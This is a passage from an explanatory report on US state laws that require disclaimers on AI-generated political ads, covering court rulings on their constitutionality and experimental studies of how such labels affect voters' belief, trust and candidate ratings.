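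The objection to the notice itself is that speakers have a right to choose what they leave out. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers open by telling potential donors how much of the money they raised reached charities, even though the figures were true. An AI disclaimer likewise takes up part of an ad and may lead viewers to distrust the rest.

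Finally, challengers say states have remedies that restrict no one's speech. The opponent can reply, reporters can check the ad, and a candidate whose reputation suffers can sue for defamation. These remedies are weakest late in a campaign, when a reply may not reach the people who saw the ad and a lawsuit will outlast the election.

### The argument for a notice

The states' best precedent is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which is famous for letting corporations spend without limit on elections. Eight of the nine justices also upheld the federal rule that political ads carry a disclaimer naming their sponsor. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to leave the disclaimer off ads for its film about Hillary Clinton, including two that lasted only ten seconds. The Court reasoned that the disclaimer helps voters evaluate what they hear and doesn't prevent anyone from speaking.

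A state can make the same argument for an AI disclaimer. Voters have an interest in knowing whether they are watching a real recording, and the ad can still run with a label. Minnesota can't make the second point, because its law bans deepfakes even when they are labelled.

The comparison with sponsor disclaimers is weak for most AI rules because they apply only to false depictions, so an official has to decide what is false and sometimes whom it hurts. Officials can require a "paid for by" line, which identifies the speaker, without judging what the ad says. Wisconsin's rule is the closest to a sponsor disclaimer because it covers AI audio and video whatever they show. Its wording, "This content generated by AI," is also purely factual. New York's "This video has been manipulated" sounds more like an accusation that the sponsor has to make against itself. A court could therefore accept the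 comparison for Wisconsin's rule but not for New York's.

### Strict and exacting scrutiny

Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts use this test for laws that single out speech because of its content, and often for laws that compel speech. Exacting scrutiny, the milder test that the Supreme Court applied to disclosure requirements in *Citizens United*, requires a substantial relation between the requirement and a sufficiently important government interest. The law must fit that interest reasonably closely but need not be the least restrictive option.

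If a committee challenged Wisconsin's notice requirement, the choice of test could easily decide the outcome. Under exacting scrutiny, the state could argue that voters want to know what is synthetic, that the notice gives them this information, and that it lasts only as long as the AI content. The state would have a good chance of winning. Under strict scrutiny, the committee could reply that Wisconsin might instead publish its own list of AI ads, pay for fact-checking or rely on defamation law. The state would then have to prove that these alternatives would fail, and it probably has no such evidence.

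### The rulings so far

| Law | Type | Ruling | Ground | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Ban, with labelled exceptions | Federal trial court, August 29, 2025: unconstitutional | First Amendment; vagueness | Permanent injunction for three plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Duties on large platforms | Same court, August 2025: invalid | Section 230 | On appeal |
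| Hawaii Act 191 | Ban, lifted by a disclaimer | Federal trial court, January 30, 2026: unconstitutional | First and Fourteenth Amendments | Permanent injunction |
| Minnesota's ban (Kohls and Franson) | Ban, labelled or not | Eighth Circuit, February 9, 2026: no preliminary injunction | Procedural | In force; case continues |
| Minnesota's ban (X Corp.) | Ban, labelled or not | Federal trial court, December 2, 2025: Section 230 claim fails | No standing to sue | Other claims undecided |
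| Montana's 2025 law | Disclaimer | Federal trial court, September 16, 2026: probably unconstitutional | First Amendment | Preliminary injunction for two plaintiffs |

The September order in Vermont's dumpster-video case was about as narrow as Montana's.

### California's ban on deceptive election content

The California cases began on July 26, 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan," posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire." He labelled it a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal," according to Spoto's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on September 17. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued minutes later.

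AB 2839 was mainly a ban on realistic digital fakes that were likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election's outcome, and it let anyone who received one sue for damages. Satirists and candidates depicting themselves could publish such material with a prescribed label, but an outside group could not make a serious attack ad lawful by labelling it.

Judge John A. Mendez blocked most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel," as the Associated Press (2024) reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) gives his full reasoning. Mendez agreed that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them, but he found that the means it chose failed strict scrutiny.

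Mendez faulted the law for covering fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that could help one. He treated this as viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow. He also faulted the law for giving candidates and broadcasters options it denied to other speakers, and for letting people sue over a video that had not harmed them, unlike in a defamation case.

The two sides' experts disagreed about whether less restrictive remedies would work. California's expert said that people remember deepfakes and that they spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checks, and to X's chatbot Grok. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs because strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, and California had not shown that the alternatives would fail. His reasoning works better for posts than for ads, since a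 note on X does not appear when the same video airs on television.

He also found the law too vague. An AI video of a candidate promising open borders may please her base and repel everyone else, so whether it harms her depends on who sees it. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's video.

The permanent injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee (a satirical news site) and Kelly Chang Rickert. Other people would have to raise the same objections themselves, though California would have little to gain by enforcing the law against them. The case did not cover AB 2355, the state's separate rule that political committees disclose AI in their ads.

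### Why Mendez rejected the milder test

California had asked Mendez to treat the satire label as a campaign disclosure and apply the milder test. He refused, writing that satirists work in a creative setting, where any compelled sentence is an intrusion, and that even a pure transparency rule triggers strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech.

Only the first reason is easy to reconcile with *Citizens United*. A sponsor disclaimer on a campaign ad is also compelled noncommercial speech, and the Supreme Court upheld it under the milder test. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, Hawaii and Montana, applied the same test to a San Francisco rule that required committees to list some of their donors' donors in their ads. So election disclosures must be at least a partial exception. It is an open question whether that exception covers notices about how an ad was made as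 well as notices about who paid for it.

Mendez suggested that California could pass narrower laws that target lies about when, where and how to vote, target speech that actually intimidates voters, or let only harmed candidates sue. He also faulted the satire label because, on its own, it would have required a notice on jokes but not on malicious fakes. A general disclaimer rule would avoid that fault, though by his reasoning it would still face strict scrutiny.

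### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to a disclaimer law than California's, because it exempted labelled ads from its ban. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the law's central clause, which covered anyone who recklessly distributed deceptive media while disregarding the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters." Every political ad is meant to change how people vote, so the condition about voting behavior barely narrowed the law.

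Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the plaintiffs, The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, finding that the act "discriminates based on content and speaker," according to The Washington Times (2026). She therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the act failed. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the act an overly broad response to deepfakes and the ruling a victory for satire.

The Montana ruling matters most for disclaimers because the state's law allows AI ads if sponsors label them. The law applies within 60 days of an election to AI depictions of a candidate or party made "with the intent to injure" their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter," as quoted in MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

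Former legislator Dan Bartel and his committee, Accountability in State Government, sent mailers with AI images of legislators. Some showed them holding pride flags, and one showed a supporter of a gas tax bill pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The legislators and their allies complained to Montana's campaign regulator, Chris Gallus. Bartel and the committee sued, arguing that the state was discriminating against speech based on its content and viewpoint, compelling them to use sentences the government had drafted, and applying vague standards.

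Montana's statute, as published by the Montana Legislature, exempts satire and parody, and a gas pump that dispenses cash is an obvious candidate for the exemption. Just before the August 21 hearing, Gallus classified the mailers as satire and proposed to dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. By then, three complaints had been pending for months. Judge Susan Watters still found the fear of enforcement legitimate because of the primary-season complaints and how Gallus had handled them, Lutey reported.

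Montana lost at this preliminary stage even though its law exempted satire, which complicates a common explanation of the earlier cases. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the California and Hawaii defeats to missing satire exemptions. Those gaps did hurt the states, but California's law also failed because of its viewpoint test, its vagueness and its broad right to sue.

### Minnesota's ban is still in force

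Minnesota has the harshest of these laws and has so far kept it. Kohls and state Representative Mary Franson sued in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit refused Franson a preliminary injunction because she waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for one. Kohls lost because his video was labeled as parody and so fell outside the ban.

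Neither point settles whether a state can make a political deepfake a crime. The court denied emergency relief but let the lawsuit continue, so its ruling is not an approval of the ban. A defendant could still raise the First Amendment at trial.

X Corp., which owns the social network X, brought a separate challenge. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, put its constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). No court appears to have ruled on those claims since, or on the First Amendment objections to the bans in Texas and Maryland.

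### What Section 230 decided

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents states from holding a website liable for what its users post. Courts can therefore block a state law under Section 230 without deciding what the First Amendment allows.

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to take reports of deceptive election content and remove it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) is based on Section 230. Legal Newsline notes that the ruling did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment and applied to only two platforms. California separately agreed not to enforce the law against Kohls and the other plaintiffs.

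In Minnesota, the same argument failed without a ruling on its merits. The state's ban requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had said it was indifferent to why users post deepfakes. Judge Provinzino therefore concluded that X was not at risk of prosecution and had no standing to sue, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

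Section 230 would not protect the sponsor of an unlabelled ad, because the immunity covers only content provided by someone else. A campaign that commissions a deepfake of its opponent is responsible for that content. A disclaimer rule that applies only to sponsors would therefore stand even if Section 230 preempted every duty on platforms.

### A parody under a full-screen notice

AB 2839 required the satire label to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. If a phone video measured 1,080 by 1,920 pixels and its biggest caption used letters 180 pixels high and about half as wide, the required sentence, "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody," would need six lines and fill roughly two-thirds of the picture. The label would have covered most of Kohls's mock ad. Mendez concluded that a mandatory disclaimer "would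 kill the joke."

A requirement for a notice that large should fail under either test. Mendez cited a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision against a health warning that would have filled only 20 percent of a soft-drink ad, and the Constitution protects commercial ads less than political speech. California could have fixed the size problem by allowing smaller letters.

The right outcome is less clear when the notice is small. Florida's notice would take up 4 percent of the picture's height and leave the joke visible. Kohls had labelled his video voluntarily, so he can hardly claim that every label ruins a parody. He can still claim the right to choose the label's words and placement. That claim is strong for a satirist posting for free but weaker for a campaign that buys 30 seconds of television, where the law already requires a sponsor line.

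Exempting satire altogether creates another difficulty, because satire most needs a notice when people mistake it for the real thing. California's lawyers argued early in the case that a voter could have taken the Harris video as genuine, but later argued that parody falls outside the law because it doesn't claim to be authentic. An exemption also gives attack ads a ready defense, as Bruce Blakeman's campaign showed in New York, and requires an official to decide what counts as satire.

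The Eighth Circuit's reading of Minnesota's law may be the best way to resolve the constitutional problem, because it lets a comedian avoid the ban by making the fakery obvious in whatever words suit the joke. But whoever makes the fake has to guess what a reasonable person would believe, and faces a criminal penalty for guessing wrong.

### Features that failed and features no court has decided

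Trial judges have rejected oversized notices, lawsuits by people who were not harmed, takedown duties for platforms, and rules that apply only to content that hurts a candidate. The last of these matters most for other states, because Florida's intent-to-injure condition resembles the California and Montana tests, and Vermont's rule for candidates depends on injury to reputation. A challenger to either the Florida or the Vermont law would have useful precedents.

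Exemptions for broadcasters are less clearly a constitutional weakness. Mendez considered California's lighter rules for them to be discrimination between speakers, but federal law bars stations from censoring candidates' ads, which gives a state a good reason to treat stations differently.

Courts that have ruled on the merits have upheld very little of the state laws on AI in political ads. States can cite the finding that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but they can't yet cite a decision upholding an AI disclaimer requirement. Minnesota's ban survived because of a late filing and a labelled video, not because a court upheld it on the merits.

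No court appears to have ruled on the simplest kind of disclaimer law, which requires political committees to add a short, factual notice to any ad with AI content, whether the ad is flattering or hostile, true or false. Wisconsin's statute and California's AB 2355 come closest to this kind of law. Such a rule avoids the viewpoint problem and most resembles the sponsor disclaimer that the Supreme Court upheld, but it also requires notices on generated handshakes and crowds that few voters worry about. Limiting the rule to harmful deepfakes burdens less speech but makes the law more vulnerable to the charge that legislators are choosing which speech to burden.

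The California appeal may not settle whether the Constitution allows a disclaimer requirement. The state filed it in September 2025, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes the plaintiffs' March 2026 brief as a defense of the ruling on AB 2655, the platform law. The Ninth Circuit could decide that case on Section 230 alone, without ruling on disclaimers.

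## What an AI disclaimer does for voters

States that defend disclaimer rules in court argue that the notices help voters judge what they see. A notice can do that only if viewers see it. It may then correct a false belief about what happened, change their view of the candidate under attack, or change their view of the sponsor. A notice can have some of these effects without the others. For example, a viewer may learn that a candidate's confession to taking bribes is fake and think less of the campaign that made it, but still suspect the candidate of taking bribes.

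### An early test of state labels

In 2024 Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested the labels that Michigan and Florida require. About 1,000 people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Brennen described the design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Each participant saw two ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races. The candidates appeared as Republicans, Democrats or neither, and the ads had one of the two labels or none:

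- Michigan's label told viewers that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and showed "speech or conduct that did not occur."
- Florida's told them only that generative AI had created some or all of it.

The labels led participants to rate the candidates who used AI as less trustworthy and less appealing, though Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small." In attack ads without a label, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label lowered the attacker's ratings and left the target's unchanged, which the researchers had not predicted.

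The labels lowered participants' ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not necessarily of candidates from the other party, whose ratings were already so low that a label could hardly reduce them further. Brennen thinks the labels therefore matter more than the small average effects suggest. Political ads rarely change which candidate someone prefers, but they can persuade supporters to donate and vote, and supporters are the viewers who reacted to the labels.

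### Notices that viewers miss

Brennen attributed the small effects partly to viewers not noticing the labels. Engadget reported that as many as 37 percent of participants recalled no language about AI. Some of them may have read the label and answered correctly, because Michigan's label doesn't mention AI. People who saw that version generally guessed that the ad's makers had used something like video editing.

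In a later experiment by the AAPC Foundation, described in Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, a disclaimer's effect depended on its type size. The researchers made two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate from the same script, one with no AI content and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Participants saw either version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Many missed the notice when it was in small type, but in larger type it measurably reduced their trust. A state that prescribes the notice's wording but not its type size therefore leaves much of the notice's effect up to the sponsor.

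An icon may be a poor substitute for a written disclaimer. Winslow reports in *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* on a test of labels on commercial video ads. Of the respondents, 42 percent preferred an icon, but the icon did the least to make viewers aware of the AI.

### Correcting a false belief

Labels make people believe fabricated images less. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. A label saying that the post contained AI-generated media lowered belief in its claims by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief among people who saw no label to about the 44th. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In a second experiment, a label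 that disclosed AI and warned that the image "could mislead people" lowered it by 0.34.

These results favor wording like Vermont's, which says that the events did not occur, over wording like Wisconsin's, which says only that AI generated the content. But Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels on 877 German Instagram users and found that both reduced belief by about 0.27 standard deviations. *It Works When It Works*, a pair of experiments on political images, found that labels told people how an image was made but did not affect whether they thought it was true.

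Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran the experiment closest to a fabricated confession ad in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They filmed an actor as John Carter, a fictional local official who seems to admit on a hidden camera that he took a bribe, and made a deepfake version by swapping in another actor's face. Before watching, some participants read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video." Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group saw the real video with background noise covering the incriminating words.

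The table gives the share of participants in the second experiment who judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General reminder about deepfakes | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Statement that this video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |
| Control group (admission inaudible) | | 10.4% |

On a guilt scale from −3 to 3, people who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14, those who saw it with the specific warning averaged 0.62, and the control group averaged −0.29. The specific warning removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. People who didn't believe the warning accounted for only some of the remaining effect. Of the 47 participants who saw either warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, 21 still relied on its content to conclude that Carter was guilty.

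That experiment had only 34 to 48 people in each group. The scenario was also fictional, so participants may have treated the video as part of a story in which Carter really did take the money. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The objection about sample size does not apply to a larger study, but the one about fiction does. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, recruited 1,250 people in Britain for their first experiment. Some watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast says she saw a local politician drive away from a hit-and-run crash. The warning said the video had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false." This lowered guilt scores by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, but warned participants still thought the politician guiltier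 than did people who had never seen the video. Florida's AI law would probably not require a notice on such an ad, because the law covers false depictions of real people and the witness is invented.

Disclaimers in ads probably do less to correct viewers than these warnings did. Participants read each warning on its own before the video began, and Spearing's team kept theirs on screen for at least five seconds. A line of text at the bottom of an ad competes for viewers' attention with everything else in the picture.

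A label may have no effect when the message doesn't depend on a recording being real. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were. Doubt about the labels doesn't explain this result, since 94.6 percent of those who saw one believed it, according to the study's earlier version, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). If the result carries over to video, a notice on an ad in which a synthetic narrator argues about taxes would not make the argument any less persuasive.

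### What the attacked candidate gains

The person in a fabricated video has the most to gain from a disclaimer, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In the New York University study, the label did not change opinions of the attacked candidate, but it lowered the attacker's rating. "The candidate who was attacked was actually rated more trustworthy" than the attacker, Brennen said, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. In a two-person race, the attacker's lower rating still helps the attacked candidate somewhat.

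The warnings about Carter and the hit-and-run driver did reduce belief in their guilt. The results may differ because a convincing confession does more damage, which leaves more for a warning to correct. Brennen's attack ads seem to have done their targets little harm even without a label.

Some of that damage remains even with a warning. In their first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also asked whether Carter was suitable for public office. Warned participants rated his unsuitability at 1.45 on the same seven-point scale, compared with 0.13 in the control group. An opponent can benefit if voters think Carter is unfit for the job, even if they aren't certain about the bribe.

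### What the sponsor loses

In the AAPC Foundation's experiment, approval of the message "declined sharply" as soon as the notice appeared. Viewers paid more attention to the ad at that point but also became more critical of it. People less familiar with technology were more likely to report a loss of trust. Campaigns & Elections reported the direction of these effects but not their size. The consultants' association has a stake in this finding because its members have to comply with disclaimer rules, but Brennen's team also found a penalty.

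The notice also reduced trust in the version of the ad that contained no AI. Viewers were reacting to the notice itself, so a sponsor may lose about as much trust by disclosing a generated handshake as by disclosing a fabricated confession. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which tested political news posts on 11,044 people in two experiments, similarly found that labels on AI images made people less willing to believe and share the posts even when the claims were true.

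Legislators would arguably want a label to reduce trust in the sponsor of an ad with a fabricated confession, but the same loss of trust is a side effect when the ad shows a handshake. Broad laws like Wisconsin's produce more of this side effect, yet Brennen's participants also preferred broad labelling. They gave the least support to the policy most states had chosen, which requires labels only on deceptive uses of AI.

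Commercial advertisers seem to avoid the penalty. In the test Winslow describes, ads with a text label scored between 40 and 49 for how well viewers remembered them, compared with 36 for ads without one. But these scores measure memory rather than trust, and a campaign gains little if voters remember its message but no longer believe it.

### When only some ads have a label

If viewers get used to seeing AI disclaimers, they may assume an ad without one is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It could matter a great deal in a campaign where about a quarter of known AI ads are labelled, because those labels would make the unlabelled ones more believable.

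Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the idea by showing each participant 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly on political topics. Six had AI images and six had real photographs. In the labelled groups, three of the six AI images had a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.09 and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.019. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the latter was not statistically significant. Part of the increase may therefore be beneficial, since people are right to trust real photographs more.

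*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. It suggests that seeing a labelled image implied that unlabelled ones were authentic but also made people more suspicious of images in general, and that these effects roughly cancelled out.

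None of these experiments used political ads, and there appears to be no published test that did. If the German results carried over to political ads, labels would reduce overall belief in AI ads as long as labelled ads made up more than about 17 percent of AI ad views. This threshold, calculated from the German results, would fall to about 11 percent using the smaller estimate for AI images alone. The Wesleyan Media Project's figure of 27 percent is above both thresholds, but it is a share of ads rather than views and is probably too high. The boost to unlabelled ads might also shrink if labels were rarer than in the experiment, since viewers would have less reason to expect them.

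### What voters say they want

Voters object to fabrication itself more than to the lack of a notice. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, compares answers with and without disclosure from the AAPC Foundation's October 2026 poll of 1,568 likely voters:

| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable without disclosure | Unacceptable with disclosure |
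|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
| Voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure changed few minds about any of these. The consultants in the AAPC's earlier survey were much more forgiving of some uses when they came with a notice. The 84 percent is striking because candidates presumably agree to have their own voices imitated, and many disclaimer laws would not require a notice when they do. Respondents might have been more accepting of Bobby Rush's repaired voice, but the pollsters didn't ask about illness.

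In a Marist University survey in March 2026, 85 percent of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, FiftyPlusOne reported. People could expect this whether they favored labels, bans or neither.

A campaign can't tell from disapproval in a poll how people will vote, because a voter can find an ad unacceptable and still absorb its message. Julie Sweet, the AAPC's director of advocacy, told Greenwood that campaigns still want "to get to 50 percent plus one," so they judge the technology by whether it helps.

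### Why a sponsor might leave the notice out

If a disclaimer reduces support for the sponsor, the sponsor has a reason to omit it where that is legal and to make it small where it is required. This motive is inferred from the experiments. No campaign appears to have said publicly that it omitted a disclaimer to avoid losing votes, though Sweet said the foundation's research had found "a penalty on trust and credibility and believability."

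In some states, the penalty for omitting a disclaimer is too small to outweigh even a slight loss in the ad's effectiveness. If a disclaimer made a $550,000 ad (the September average for unlabelled ads) 1 percent less effective, the sponsor would lose the equivalent of $5,500 in advertising, more than five times Wisconsin's maximum fine for a violation. Nobody has measured that percentage for real ads. Minnesota's threat of a forfeited office is a stronger reason to label, but no label is certain to satisfy the state's law.

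FiftyPlusOne draws nearly the opposite lesson from the AAPC Foundation's experiment, arguing that AI ads themselves may backfire. Its example is the Citizens for Sanity ad in which James Talarico sings about transgender children. But that ad had no disclaimer, and in the experiment it was the disclaimer that lowered trust. A sponsor might therefore conclude from the study that it is safest to use AI without disclosing it.

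Campaigns had other reasons to omit a notice. Many ran ads where no law required one, and Bruce Blakeman's campaign said viewers already knew his videos were AI. Some campaigns may not have known the rules. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found signs of AI in 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images it tested from candidates' materials, with almost no disclosure. Being subject to a state AI law made little or no difference to how much AI the study detected in a candidate's materials. These results are equally consistent with campaigns having an incentive not to disclose AI use and with campaigns being indifferent to disclosure.

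Professional norms, however, weakly favor disclosure. Only 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic ones told the AAPC that it was ethical to produce a whole ad with AI without disclosing it. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68 and 56 percent. Being caught could also hurt a sponsor more than a disclaimer would, but none of the experiments described here measured how voters react when they learn from a news report that AI was used to make an ad they had believed.

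### Whether voters stop believing anything

Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to say "I'm not going to believe anything," which makes it hard to vote based on facts. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes a similar worry, that people will assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

In a Scripps News/Talker Research poll, 43 percent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026). That figure leaves out people who never realized they had been fooled, and it may include some who wrongly thought they had been. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought even the real photograph was AI-generated. People who believed an image was AI were about 10 percentage points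 less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate the outlet highly, whether or not they were right.

General warnings can add to this distrust. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, reminding people that deepfakes exist did not make them more likely to think the video they saw was fake, but it did lower their belief in Carter's guilt. Even among people who saw the real confession, average belief in his guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.49. Spearing and colleagues cite several other studies in which general warnings reduced trust in all content but did little to help people spot deepfakes.

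Labels on particular items seem to do less harm of this kind. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a label on a news article about a proposed policy with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. In the German experiment, labels on AI images slightly increased trust in real photographs. On this evidence, a disclaimer on a specific ad is less likely to make voters cynical than repeated warnings about deepfakes, although none of these studies followed people through months of a campaign.

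Falsely calling a real video fake can also sway viewers. When Clark and Lewandowsky told participants that the real video was a deepfake, the share who relied on it to judge Carter guilty fell from 90 percent to 66 percent. A politician caught on a genuine recording can likewise dismiss it as AI, an opportunity researchers call the "liar's dividend." Ad disclaimers offer little protection against this, since an ad may lack one because the recording is real, because the law didn't require a label, or because the sponsor ignored the law.
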